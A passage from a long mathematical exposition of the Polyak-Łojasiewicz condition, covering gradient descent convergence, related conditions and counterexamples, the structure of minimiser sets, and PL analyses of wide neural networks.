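| 0 | 3 | 9.06 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 6.71 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 5.88 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 2.73 |
| 8 | 0.017 | 0.0011 |
| 9 | 0.0000024 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

After nine steps the theorem guarantees only that the loss is below 8.75. Part of the gap arises because the constant is not the best possible. The ratio f′(x)²/(2f(x)) has a minimum of about 0.175, near x = ±2.2, but even with μ = 0.175 the bound is about 620 steps. The larger part comes from using one constant everywhere. Around x = 2.2 the slope is only 1.5 while the loss is 6.8, and each step there removes about 5% of the loss. The run passes through this stretch in a few steps, but the bound applies the same slow rate to every step.

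Near the minimum, where the second derivative is 8, a step size of 1/8 is an unusually lucky choice because it cancels the leading term and takes x to roughly x³/2. With a step size of 1/16, each step halves the distance to the minimum and quarters the loss, so ten steps near the minimum still reduce the loss about a millionfold.

The traditional local analysis applies only once the iterates enter a region where f is strongly convex, which in this example is |x| < 0.96, but the PL inequality holds on the whole line.

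### Strong convexity and its weaker relatives

A function is strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangent planes by at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance from the point of tangency. Such a function has exactly one minimiser, so strong convexity excludes even linear regression when there are more parameters than data points. The loss ½(x + y − 1)² of the regression example is flat along the line x + y = 1, but it satisfies the PL condition with μ = 2. In general, least squares satisfies the condition with μ equal to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian.

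Researchers have proposed many conditions between these two. The table lists the main ones, where x̂ is the minimiser nearest to x and ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product. Each row implies the rows below it for functions with a Lipschitz gradient, though possibly with a different μ. The last column gives a function that satisfies the condition in its row but not the one above.

| Condition | Requirement for every x | Separating example |
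|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for every y | |
| Weak strong convexity | the same inequality, but only for y = x̂ | ½ dist(x, [−1, 1])² |
| Restricted secant inequality | ⟨∇f(x), x − x̂⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x̂‖² | x²(1.3 + sin(½ ln x²)) |
| Error bound | ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ μ‖x − x̂‖ | the "toilet flush" function below |
| PL condition | ½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) | none, since it is equivalent to the error bound |
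| Quadratic growth | f(x) − f* ≥ (μ/2)‖x − x̂‖² | the function with f(0) = 0 and f′(x) = x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1) |

For an L-smooth function f, the PL condition and the error bound are equivalent. The PL condition implies quadratic growth, so ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*) ≥ μ²‖x − x̂‖², and taking square roots gives the error bound. Conversely, smoothness gives f(x) − f* ≤ (L/2)‖x − x̂‖², and combining this with the error bound gives the PL condition with constant μ²/L.

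Quadratic growth does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. The last function in the table has its global minimum at 0, but it also has a critical point at 2, with a value of about 0.84. Gradient flow from any x > 2 converges to 2. All the other conditions in the table imply linear convergence to a global minimum.

Invexity is another condition weaker than convexity. A differentiable function f is invex if for all x and y there is a vector v(x, y) such that f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), v(x, y)⟩. Convexity is the case v = y − x. Craven and Glover showed in 1985 that a differentiable function is invex if and only if every critical point is a global minimum. Every PL function is therefore invex, but some invex functions, such as x⁴, are not PL.

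The 2016 paper established most of this chain, and Karimi and colleagues refined it in their 2026 retrospective with the help of Google's Gemini model. They added three conditions and showed that two of them, quasar strong convexity and strong star quasi-convexity, are equivalent to the restricted secant inequality. The error bound and the PL condition are also equivalent to each other, but the retrospective's counterexamples show that no other two conditions in the hierarchy are equivalent in general, even for invex functions. If f is convex, all the conditions from weak strong convexity down to quadratic growth are equivalent.

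They left open whether quadratic growth implies the PL condition for smooth invex functions on a compact set. It does not. Let f(0) = 0 and f′(x) = x sin²(ln|x|) + x³ near 0, with f′(0) = 0. The slope is Lipschitz and vanishes only at 0, so f is smooth and invex, and it grows quadratically because f(x) ≥ 0.07x². But at the points x = e^(−kπ) the sine vanishes and the slope is only x³, so f′(x)²/f(x) tends to zero as k grows, whereas the PL condition requires this ratio to stay above a positive constant.

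### Descending by moving away

On a line, the PL condition implies the restricted secant inequality, so the negative gradient always points towards the nearest minimiser. In the plane it need not. The retrospective's counterexample, the "toilet flush" function, is in polar coordinates

f(r, φ) = r²(1 + ½ sin(φ − 10 ln r)).

The function's only minimum is at the origin, where its value is 0. The sine term creates a valley that spirals inwards, and each full turn along the valley reduces the distance from the origin to about 53% of what it was.

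Let α = φ − 10 ln r. The squared gradient norm is r²[(2 + sin α − 5 cos α)² + ¼ cos²α], and the function value is r²(1 + ½ sin α). The factor r² cancels when we divide the first by the second, so the ratio depends only on α. The two squares are never both zero, because the first is 1 or 9 when cos α = 0. The ratio therefore has a positive minimum, and the PL condition holds.

At r = 1 and φ = −0.197, the derivative of f in the outward direction is about −3.1, so moving away from the origin lowers the loss. Gradient flow from this point first moves outwards to a distance of about 1.12, where it reaches the valley floor, and then follows the spiral inwards. Its loss falls exponentially throughout. The PL condition relates the size of the gradient to the loss but doesn't constrain the gradient's direction, so the distance to the solution can increase for a while. However, the best constant μ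 for this function is only about 0.01, while its curvature is as high as 53.

### Three papers in 1963 and one in 2016

Polyak (1963), in the Russian paper *Gradient methods for minimizing functionals*, showed that the condition is sufficient for gradient descent to converge linearly. He also proved that the iterates themselves converge at a linear rate to a particular minimiser. Łojasiewicz's paper, in French, appeared the same year. So did a German paper by Leżański, which used a condition like Polyak's to prove linear convergence in Banach spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions.

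Interest in weaker substitutes for strong convexity revived in the 1990s with Luo and Tseng's error bound, and several more conditions followed after 2010. Proofs using these conditions were often long. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt wanted to know which assumption gives the simplest proof of linear convergence for least squares. They called their answer "strong invexity" until they learned that the name was taken, and then found the two older papers by Polyak and Łojasiewicz. Their 2016 paper introduced the name "PL condition". One conference had rejected it, partly because of an error about a class of problems, and a reviewer there doubted its practical use. The paper has since been cited several thousand times and received a Test of Time award in 2026.

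### Small constants, hard proofs and noise

The retrospective also lists objections to the paper and concedes many of them. In 2015 Francis Bach raised one of the most serious, that μ may be so small that the linear rate is worse than the slower-looking 1/k rate for convex functions. Take f(x, y) = ½(x² + 10⁻⁸y²) and start from (1, 1), with L = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁸. After 100 steps, the PL bound guarantees only that the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.4999995. The standard bound for convex functions, L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2k), where x* is a minimiser, guarantees a loss of at most 0.01. The PL bound becomes the better of the two only after more than a billion steps. Proving that a PL constant exists therefore gives little information about training time without an estimate of its size.

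Verifying the condition is hard too. One can prove that a function is strongly convex by bounding its Hessian from below, or by writing it as the sum of a convex function and a strongly convex one. Karimi and colleagues know of no comparably simple test for the PL condition, and the sum of two PL functions need not satisfy it. For example, x² + 3sin²x and (x − 12)²/10 both satisfy it, but their sum has a global minimum near x = 0.31, with value 14.0, and a spurious minimum near x = 2.44, with value 16.3. Around x = 2.2, the first function rises more slowly than the second falls, so the sum decreases toward the spurious minimum. This matters for machine learning because a training loss is a sum over examples.

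The 2016 theorem on stochastic gradient descent had a different problem. It assumed that the mean squared norm of the stochastic gradient stays below a fixed number at every iterate. If this held over the whole space, it would contradict the PL condition, which makes the gradient grow at least in proportion to the distance from S. The retrospective replaces the assumption with a bound σ² on the variance of the stochastic gradient, meaning its mean squared distance from the full gradient. With a constant step η ≤ 1/L, the expected excess loss after k steps is then at most

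(1 − μη)ᵏ(f(x₀) − f*) + ηLσ²/(2μ).

The first term decays exponentially, while the second is a floor caused by the noise. Halving η halves the floor and roughly doubles the time needed to approach it. With steps that shrink like 1/k, the floor disappears and the bound decays like 1/k.

This repair removes the contradiction, but the variance bound still fails for simple regressions. With one weight x and two examples whose inputs are 1 and 2 and whose targets are 0, the two gradients are x and 4x. Each differs from their average by 1.5|x|, which grows without limit as |x| does. The noise vanishes at the solution because the model fits both examples exactly. For such cases, the retrospective cites a 2019 result by Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt that stochastic gradient descent still converges at a linear rate under the PL condition if the noise fades towards the solution.

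### Momentum

On strongly convex functions, Nesterov's momentum method needs on the order of √(L/μ) ln(1/ε) gradients, against (L/μ) ln(1/ε) for plain gradient descent. With a condition number L/μ of 10,000, that is a hundred times fewer. The proof of this faster rate does not work under the PL condition, though many other proofs for strongly convex functions do, and Karimi and colleagues originally expected all of them to.

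*On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) proves that any method that uses only gradients needs on the order of (L/μ) ln(1/ε) of them to reduce the loss to ε times its initial value on some L-smooth PL function. Plain gradient descent is therefore optimal for this class, up to a constant factor. The proof constructs a function whose coordinates are linked in a chain. If only the first k coordinates have moved from the starting point, the gradient can be non-zero only in the first k + 1, so each gradient lets the method move at most one new coordinate. The chain has t blocks of T coordinates, with T proportional to L/μ and t to ln(1/ε). After ½Tt gradients, the second half of the chain is still at its starting point and contributes more than ε times the initial loss. The proof needs a number of dimensions that grows with the condition number,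 which models with millions of parameters can accommodate.

The lower bound concerns the worst function in the class, so extra assumptions can restore acceleration. Strong quasar-convexity, a condition that is stronger than PL, had seemed a good candidate because the known bounds for momentum on such functions contain √(μ/L). Hermant (2026), in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, showed that Yue and colleagues' hard function is itself strongly quasar-convex, so that condition does not ensure the speed-up. Hermant instead adds the requirement that, for a unique minimiser x* and some a > 0,

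⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ a‖∇f(x)‖‖x − x*‖.

The number a is a lower bound on the cosine of the angle between the negative gradient and the direction to the minimiser. The toilet flush function violates this requirement for every positive a. Suppose that f(x) − f* lies between (μ₀/2)‖x − x*‖² and (L₀/2)‖x − x*‖². Up to constants, Hermant's bound for a randomised form of Nesterov's method then beats the bound for gradient descent when

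a ≥ (L₀/μ₀)^(1/4) √(μ/L).

If L/μ = 10,000 and L₀/μ₀ = 16, then a = 0.02 is enough, which allows angles up to almost 89 degrees. A version of the theorem requires good alignment only on average along the path.

The criterion is sufficient but far from necessary. For a strongly convex quadratic with condition number 10,000, a is about 0.02 and the threshold is 0.1, so the theorem does not predict a gain even though momentum is known to help. Hermant attributes the mismatch to measuring alignment and steepness each at its own worst point. In an experiment on a two-dimensional PL function whose gradient sometimes points the wrong way, momentum was slower than gradient descent at first.

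Close to a minimum, twice continuous differentiability is enough for momentum to speed up convergence. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions* (Feng and Yuan, 2026) assumes the PL inequality only near a minimiser. Let L and μ be the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian there. With the best parameters, each step of Nesterov's method multiplies the distance to its limit by about 1 − 2√μ/√(3L + μ), while gradient descent multiplies it by (L − μ)/(L + μ). For L/μ = 10,000, getting ten times closer takes about 200 steps with momentum and about 11,500 without.

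This is compatible with the lower bound, because Yue and colleagues' function is hard to minimise only until a run gets near the minimiser. There the function is a quadratic whose curvatures differ by a factor of at most five. Feng and Yuan's theorem applies only once a run is inside a neighbourhood whose size it does not specify, so it does not imply that a run gets there any faster.

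## What the minima look like when the global condition holds

Under the global PL condition every critical point is a global minimum, but that alone does not determine how many minima there are or how they are arranged. With one parameter, two separate valleys of equal depth must have a peak between them, which the condition rules out. For example, (x² − 1)² has global minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. With more parameters there are many routes from one valley to the other, and ruling out separate valleys takes a proof.

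### Why the minima form one connected set

The proof uses the length bound from the previous section. Gradient flow from any starting point x converges to a global minimum π(x) along a path no longer than √(2(f(x) − f*)/μ). The map π is continuous, for the following reasons.

1. Suppose that the path from x ends at z. Points close to z have a small excess loss, so by the length bound their own paths are short and end close to z.
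2. The path from x enters this neighbourhood of z after some finite time T.
3. Over a finite time, the flow depends continuously on where it starts. Every start close enough to x is therefore also in the neighbourhood at time T, and its path ends close to z.

Points in the set of minima S do not move under the gradient flow, so the map π, which sends each starting point to its limit, maps the whole parameter space onto S. The continuous image of a connected space is connected, so S is connected, and a PL function cannot have two isolated minima. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026) give this argument in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* and trace the construction back to Łojasiewicz's 1963 paper.

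The two-weight network, with loss ½(xy − 1)², has minima on both branches of the hyperbola xy = 1. The branches do not touch, which is enough to show that the loss fails the global condition. The saddle at the origin also shows this.

### Two minima and no other critical point

An invex function also has no critical points except global minima, so one might expect its minima to be connected too. Boumal and colleagues give a counterexample:

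f(x, y) = (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)².

The derivative in y is 2x²(x²y − x − 1), so at a critical point either x = 0 or x²y = x + 1. If x = 0, the derivative in x is 2, so there is no critical point there. If x²y = x + 1, then x is not 0 and the derivative in x reduces to 4x(x² − 1), which is 0 only at x = ±1. The only critical points are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), and f is 0 at both.

The lowest route between two valleys normally crosses a saddle. In this example, every route must cross the line x = 0, where f equals 2 and is still rising towards positive x. A route that crosses at y = 10 climbs to about 2.05, and one that crosses at y = 100 climbs to about 2.005. The highest point on the route keeps getting lower as y grows, so there is no lowest route and no saddle. At the highest point of the crossing at y = 100, the gradient norm is only about 0.00005. As y grows, the gradient norm at the highest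 point tends to zero while the loss stays above 2, so no positive μ satisfies the PL condition.

Each minimum attracts an open region of starting points. Two disjoint open regions cannot cover the whole plane, so some starting points lead to neither minimum. From these points, gradient flow follows the ridge between the valleys towards infinity, and the loss approaches 2. These points form only a curve, so a random start still leads to a global minimum. But two starts on opposite sides of the curve can be arbitrarily close and end at different minima. This cannot happen for a PL function, because π is continuous.

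The function x⁴ from the previous section is also invex without being PL, because it is too flat near its minimum. The two-valley function, by contrast, has a positive definite Hessian at both minima and satisfies the PL inequality on every bounded region, with a constant that depends on the region. It fails the global condition only because these constants tend to zero as the region grows. Having no spurious minima and no saddles is therefore weaker than the PL condition, even for functions whose Hessian is positive definite at every minimum.

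### The shape of the minima close up

Connectedness does not determine whether S is a smooth curve, a fan of lines or something rougher. Rebjock and Boumal settled this for twice continuously differentiable functions by showing that four properties are equivalent near a minimum. Three are the PL condition, the error bound and quadratic growth, each restricted to a neighbourhood of the minimum. The fourth is the Morse–Bott property, which means that the minima form a smooth surface and the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. Passing from one property to another may require a smaller neighbourhood and an arbitrarily small reduction in μ.

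Without continuous second derivatives, quadratic growth is weaker than the PL condition even arbitrarily close to a minimum, as the previous section's example with slope x sin²(ln|x|) + x³ shows. The function's second derivative oscillates as x approaches 0 and has no limit, so the theorem does not apply.

S is smooth because the PL inequality restricts the Hessian at each minimum. If the Hessian at a minimum has a positive eigenvalue λ, a step of length t along the corresponding direction raises the loss by about λt²/2 and produces a slope of about λt. The PL inequality then requires ½λ²t² ≥ μλt²/2, which means λ ≥ μ. Every eigenvalue at a minimum is therefore either zero or at least μ. Eigenvalues vary continuously along S, so none can cross the gap between 0 and μ, and all nearby minima have the same number k of positive eigenvalues. The k components of the gradient along the curved directions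 vanish on a smooth surface of dimension p − k. Under the PL condition the remaining components are negligible by comparison, so they vanish there too and the surface consists of minima.

A function with only one continuous derivative can have a less regular set of minima. Rebjock and Boumal's example, which they credit to Criscitiello, is

f(x, y) = x²y²/(x² + y²), with f(0, 0) = 0.

Dividing the squared gradient norm by f gives 4(x⁶ + y⁶)/(x² + y²)³, which is never below 1, so the PL condition holds on the whole plane with μ = ½. The minima are the two coordinate axes, which form a cross that is not a smooth curve at the origin. The second derivatives of f are not continuous there. At every other point of the x-axis, the curvature of f in the y-direction is 2, because f is approximately y² nearby. At the origin that curvature is 0, because f is zero all along the y-axis.

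Extra smoothness also limits the possible Łojasiewicz exponents. Rebjock and Boumal show that if f has three continuous derivatives and satisfies the local inequality at a minimum with an exponent of at most 2/3, then it satisfies the PL condition there. The smallest exponent for which the inequality holds is therefore either ½, as for x², or above 2/3, as for x⁴. The function |x|³ has exponent exactly 2/3, but the result doesn't apply to it because its third derivative jumps at 0.

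### No holes and no edges

The end-point map gives more than connectedness. A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously to one of its points without leaving itself. A line, a plane and a disc are contractible, but a circle is not. The whole parameter space is contractible, since every point can slide along a straight line to a chosen point z. If z is in S, applying π to this motion gives

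π((1 − t)x + tz), with t running from 0 to 1,

which starts at x for every x in S, ends at z, and never leaves S. So S is contractible as well.

The global condition rules out a ring of minima. For example, (x² + y² − 1)² is zero on the unit circle and has a local maximum with value 1 at the centre. The PL inequality therefore fails at the centre, although it holds outside any small disc around it. *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity* (Ben Nejma, 2025) makes the same point with the squared distance to a sphere, smoothed near the centre.

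If f is twice continuously differentiable, S also has no edge, because near each of its points it is a complete piece of smooth surface. A bounded, closed surface without an edge, such as a circle or a sphere, is contractible only if it is a single point. So if S is bounded, f has exactly one minimum. Ben Nejma proved this theorem and learned afterwards that Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had already published a similar proof in a blog post. The 2026 paper obtains it as a corollary. The theorem can fail if f is not twice continuously differentiable. For example, ½ dist(x, [−1, 1])² satisfies the PL condition and its minima fill an interval, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at each end.

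Twice differentiable PL functions have either a single minimum or an unbounded continuum of them. If an over-parameterised model satisfied the condition on the whole parameter space, its exact fits to the data would have to include ones with arbitrarily large parameters.

When the minimum is unique, Ben Nejma concludes that f is strongly convex on some set of the form {f ≤ a} around it. Karimi and colleagues partly agree with a criticism of their work, that PL functions are "basically" strongly convex. Ben Nejma's theorem supports this criticism only near the minimum, and it does not specify a. For example, x² + 3sin²x is strongly convex near 0 but not everywhere. Ben Nejma says that "essentially" in the paper's title refers to the topology of the level sets, and that the theorem does not compare PL and strongly convex functions as optimisation problems.

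The toilet flush function's valley spirals around the origin at every scale, so there are points arbitrarily close to the minimum where moving away lowers the loss. A strongly convex function has no such points, so by the theorem, the toilet flush function cannot be twice continuously differentiable at the origin.

### Every smooth PL function is a sum of squares

Boumal and colleagues' main theorem describes f itself. Assume that f has continuous derivatives of every order and satisfies the PL condition on the whole parameter space. Let m be the dimension of S, and let k = p − m. Then

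f(x) = f* + ‖φ(x)‖²

for a smooth map φ from the parameter space to k-dimensional space, and φ is a submersion. This means that from any x, a small move in a suitable direction changes φ(x) in whatever direction one chooses. The end point π(x) and the vector φ(x) together also identify x: for each minimum in S and each k-dimensional vector, there is exactly one x that has them.

The function (y − x²)² is a simple example. Its minima form the parabola y = x², and φ(x, y) = y − x². It satisfies the PL condition with μ = 2, because its squared gradient norm is 4(1 + 4x²)(y − x²)². It is not convex, because (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are both minima but the loss is 1 at their midpoint, (0, 1).

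The squared loss of a network is already a sum of squares, so for such a loss only the submersion is new information. A partial converse is easy to prove. Let f(x) = ½‖F(x) − b‖², and let DF be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs. Suppose that for some σ > 0, ‖DF(x)ᵀv‖ ≥ σ‖v‖ for every x and every vector v. The gradient of f is DFᵀ(F − b), so its norm is at least σ√(2f), and f satisfies the PL condition with μ = σ². For the two-weight network, DF is the row (y, x), which is zero at the origin, so no such σ exists.

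The proof of the theorem builds φ in three stages.

1. For each minimum z, take all the starting points from which gradient flow ends at z. They form a smooth k-dimensional set, and on this set f still satisfies the PL condition, with z as its only minimum.
2. On one of these sets, assign to each point x a k-dimensional vector. Its direction is the direction from which the flow from x arrives at z, and its squared length is f(x) − f*. For this to work, different paths must arrive from different directions. Most paths would normally arrive along the direction of least curvature, so the proof first deforms the space near z until the curvature is the same in all directions.
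3. Extend the vectors to the other sets. Because S is contractible, every minimum can slide within S to one reference minimum. Each starting point slides along with its end point, moving perpendicular to the set it belongs to. The gradient always points along that set, so f stays constant during the slide. The PL condition keeps the starting point within √(2(f(x) − f*)/μ) of its end point, so it cannot escape to infinity on the way.

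The theorem requires infinitely many derivatives. Boumal and colleagues expect finitely many to be enough, but whether two or three suffice is an open question.

### When new coordinates make f a quadratic

If S can be smoothly flattened into ordinary m-dimensional space, flat coordinates on S can be combined with φ. In the resulting coordinates y₁, …, yₚ,

f = f* + yₘ₊₁² + … + yₚ²,

which is a convex quadratic. For (y − x²)² the coordinates u = x and v = y − x² are enough, and the function becomes v².

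Such coordinates always exist when S has dimension at most 2, but some contractible spaces of dimension 3 don't have them. Whitehead found the first in 1935, while correcting an earlier claim that none existed. Every loop in the Whitehead manifold can shrink to a point, but some loops far from the centre can do so only by passing back through the central region. In ordinary three-dimensional space, a loop far enough out can always shrink without coming near the centre.

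Boumal and colleagues prove that every contractible manifold, including the Whitehead manifold, is the minimiser set of some smooth PL function, up to a smooth deformation, as long as the parameter space has at least one more dimension than the manifold. So with four or more parameters, some PL functions cannot be turned into a quadratic by any change of coordinates. Adding a single parameter that has no effect on the loss always makes such a change of coordinates possible.

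The global PL condition restricts how S sits in the parameter space as well as its shape. In three dimensions, the minima of a smooth PL function can form a curved line that stretches to infinity in both directions, but the line cannot be knotted.

These results do not make training faster. The theorem does not bound how much the new coordinates stretch distances away from S, so a function may be exactly quadratic in coordinates that are useless for computation. Boumal and colleagues list finding such bounds as an open problem and say a solution could help to analyse algorithms.

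### How much of the inequality the geometry needs

The global condition requires the gradient to keep growing with the loss, and many standard problems fail this requirement far from their minima. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, considers a logistic regression with one weight x and two examples, for which the loss is

log(1 + eˣ) + log(1 + e⁻²ˣ).

The loss grows without limit in both directions, while its slope always stays between −2 and 1. A similar example from control theory is the problem of finding the feedback gain g > 0 that brings a simple system to rest at the lowest cost, where the cost is (1 + g²)/(2g). When g starts large, the slope is close to ½, so under gradient flow the cost first falls at a nearly constant rate of about ¼. It falls exponentially only when g is near the best value, 1.

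In August 2026 Sontag showed that both problems nevertheless have the structure that Boumal and colleagues found. The proof replaces the single constant μ with one constant for each height: for every ρ > 0 there must be a c > 0 such that

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ c(f(x) − f*) wherever f(x) − f* ≤ ρ.

The constant may shrink as ρ grows. Under this "semiglobal" condition, S is still a contractible manifold and f is still a sum of squares. But f may not grow quadratically far from S, and estimates that depend on quadratic growth may fail. For example, log(1 + x²) satisfies the semiglobal condition but grows more slowly than any positive power of x.

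Two parts of the inequality are still needed. Near the minima, the exponent has to be ½. For example, the function e⁻ˣ satisfies |f′| = f − f*, a Łojasiewicz inequality with exponent 1, and it has no minimum. At higher losses, for any two values a < b above f*, the slope must stay above some positive number at all points whose loss lies between a and b, however far away they are. The function with two isolated minima violates this for a = 2 and b = 3, because its ridge runs out to infinity at heights just above 2 and the slope along it tends to zero.

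It is therefore not enough for the inequality to hold on every bounded region with a constant that depends on the region. Ben Nejma remarks that S is contractible under this weaker assumption, but the function with two isolated minima is a counterexample. Sontag warns about the same distinction and gives a one-dimensional example in which the conclusions fail.

### A continuum of equal minima

The global condition rules out spurious minima and multiple isolated minima, but it allows an unbounded continuum of minima with equal loss. Training can reach every point of this continuum, since Ben Nejma proves that if f is not constant, each minimum is the end point of at least one path that starts outside S.

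The minimum that gradient flow reaches depends on both the starting point and the choice of coordinates, and the PL constant does not capture either effect. For (y − x²)², gradient flow from (1, 0) keeps x·e²ʸ constant, so it ends at the point on the parabola y = x² where x·e²ʸ = 1, which is about (0.55, 0.30). In the coordinates u = x and v = y − x², the same function is v². Gradient flow in these coordinates changes only v, so from the same starting point it ends at u = 1 and v = 0, which is (1, 1) in the original coordinates.

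The PL constant is 2 in both coordinate systems, and the loss falls to zero exponentially in both. In the original coordinates, however, the curvature across the valley is about 4.4 at the first end point and 10 at the second. The loss equals f* and the gradient is zero at both points, so no inequality that involves only the loss and its gradient can distinguish them.

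## The condition on a region, and how far neural networks satisfy it

A function that satisfies the global PL condition has one connected set of minima and no other critical points. The loss functions of standard neural networks generally have neither property.

If a network has one hidden layer and its activation is 0 at 0, as with the hyperbolic tangent, the gradient is zero when every weight is zero. Each output weight then multiplies a hidden unit whose value is 0, and each hidden weight affects the output only through an output weight of 0, so changing any single weight leaves every output at 0. The loss at this point is ½Σᵢbᵢ², which is above f* whenever the network can do better than always answering 0. If the output also includes a constant term, the gradient is also zero when that term equals the average answer and everything else is zero.

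The arrangement of the minima is a separate obstacle. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights does not change the network's output, so every solution has copies elsewhere in parameter space. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies a student network that learns to imitate a teacher, a fixed sum of k ReLU units, under mean squared error over Gaussian inputs. If the student also has k units, its global minima are exactly the k! ways of matching student units to teacher units, and each is isolated. For k = 6 there are 720, but a PL function cannot have even two isolated global minima. If the student has more units than the teacher, the copies can join into a continuum, but that does not remove critical points like the one at zero.

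### The inequality on part of parameter space

The weaker condition requires the PL inequality only on a region R:

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for every x in R.

Papers call it PL* or local PL, and some leave out the factor ½, which doubles the constant.

The double well f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)² has slope x(x² − 1), so f′(x)² = 4x²f(x). The inequality therefore holds with μ = ½ on the half-line x ≥ ½ and, by symmetry, on x ≤ −½. It fails on any region that contains 0, where the slope is 0 and the loss is ¼. Each half-line contains one global minimum, at 1 or −1, and gradient flow reaches the one with the same sign as its starting point. Starting from x = 0.01, the flow reaches x = ½ at about t = 4.1, and from then on the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−t).

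If the inequality holds only on a region, it does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum when the path leaves that region. For the two-weight network with loss ½(xy − 1)², the squared gradient norm is 2(x² + y²) times the loss, so the inequality holds with μ = 1 everywhere outside the unit disc. Gradient flow from (1, −1) starts in this region with loss 2. It moves in a straight line into the disc and converges to the saddle at the origin, where the loss is ½.

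The length bound √(2h/μ), where h is the excess loss at the start, supplies the missing guarantee. If the inequality holds on a ball around the start with a radius r greater than this length, the path cannot reach the edge of the ball, so it ends at a global minimum inside. Sourav Chatterjee put this into a single criterion in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*. For a loss that is never negative, let α(x₀, r) be the infimum of ‖∇f(x)‖²/f(x) over all points of the ball around x₀ with radius r where f is not zero. The criterion is

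4f(x₀) < r²α(x₀, r) for some r > 0.

Since α is 2μ when f* = 0, this means exactly that the length bound is less than r. The criterion implies, rather than assumes, that the ball contains a point with zero loss. It also implies the bound f(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt)f(x₀). Gradient descent with small enough steps also stays in the ball and converges exponentially.

For the double well, the criterion holds for positive starts between about 0.82 and 1.41, although gradient flow reaches the minimum at 1 from every positive start. From x₀ = 2, for example, the best choice is r = 1, which gives α = 4, but 4f(x₀) is 9. The criterion is this strict because the ball extends equally far in every direction and one constant must hold throughout it, including at the points nearest to 0.

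### The tangent kernel

For the squared loss, the constant on a region comes from a matrix. As in the previous section, the gradient is DFᵀ(F − b), so with K = DF·DFᵀ

‖∇f‖² = (F − b)ᵀK(F − b) ≥ λ_min(K)‖F − b‖² = 2λ_min(K)f.

The loss therefore satisfies the PL inequality wherever the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ. K, the tangent kernel, has one row and one column per training example. For the two-weight network, K is the single number x² + y².

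Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, built a general theory on this bound. They argue that convexity is unsuitable for analysing over-parameterised models, even close to a solution, because the solutions usually form a curved surface. In the two-weight network, for example, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at any point where xy is slightly above 1, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of any minimum. But the kernel is well away from zero at these points.

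If K is singular at some point, then for some training answers b the gradient there is zero but the loss is not, so the inequality fails at that point. With p parameters and n examples, the singular points should form a set of dimension n − 1, which is small compared with p when the network is heavily over-parameterised. Liu and colleagues conclude that the inequality should hold on most of parameter space. This heuristic only counts dimensions, so it doesn't determine how small μ is or whether training passes close to a singular point.

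When there are fewer parameters than examples, K is singular everywhere. Robin, Scaman and Lelarge, in *Convergence beyond the over-parameterized regime using Rayleigh quotients*, point out that the derivation above needs a bound only in the direction of the error F − b. For example, the regression with one weight x, inputs 1 and 2, and both targets 0 has a kernel with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and eigenvalues 0 and 5. The error is always a multiple of (1, 2), which is the eigenvector for 5, so the loss satisfies the PL condition with μ = 5 even though λ_min(K) = 0. Making such an argument for a nonlinear network requires some knowledge of which errors can occur.

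### Very wide networks

Liu and colleagues' main theorem gives a guarantee for gradient descent when F changes by at most G times the distance moved and the PL inequality holds on the ball around x₀ with radius 2G‖F(x₀) − b‖/μ.

1. While the run is in the ball, each step of a suitably small size η multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ. It therefore multiplies the error norm ‖F − b‖ by at most 1 − ημ/2.
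2. The gradient norm is at most G‖F − b‖, so the step lengths are bounded by a geometric series that starts at ηG‖F(x₀) − b‖ and shrinks by the factor 1 − ημ/2 each time.
3. The sum of this series is 2G‖F(x₀) − b‖/μ, which is the radius of the ball. The run never leaves, and it converges exponentially fast to an exact fit inside the ball.

The ball's radius is of order 1/μ. Every exact fit is at least ‖F(x₀) − b‖/G away from x₀, so the ball cannot be arbitrarily small.

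It remains to show that λ_min(K) stays above μ throughout the ball, and this is where width matters. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units and output

F(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·u)

for an input u, where all weights start as independent standard Gaussian numbers. The kernel entry for two inputs u and u′ is the average over the m units of

σ(wⱼ·u)σ(wⱼ·u′) + aⱼ²σ′(wⱼ·u)σ′(wⱼ·u′)(u·u′).

For large m this average barely depends on the random draw. The second derivatives of F are nonzero only for pairs of weights in the same unit, and each carries the factor 1/√m, so the Hessian of the output shrinks roughly like 1/√m. Within distance R of the start, K changes by at most 2G√n·R times the largest Hessian norm. If the network is wide enough, K therefore stays almost constant on a ball of any fixed radius. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz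 Conditions* describes the same effect as the outputs becoming approximately affine in the parameters.

The bad critical points still exist, but they are far from the ball. For example, the point where all weights are zero is about √p away from a Gaussian initialization with p weights, while the radius of the ball does not grow with p.

The width this argument needs is enormous. For ℓ hidden layers and a linear output layer, Liu and colleagues require m to be at least of order

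n / (μ^(6ℓ+2)(λ₀ − μ)²),

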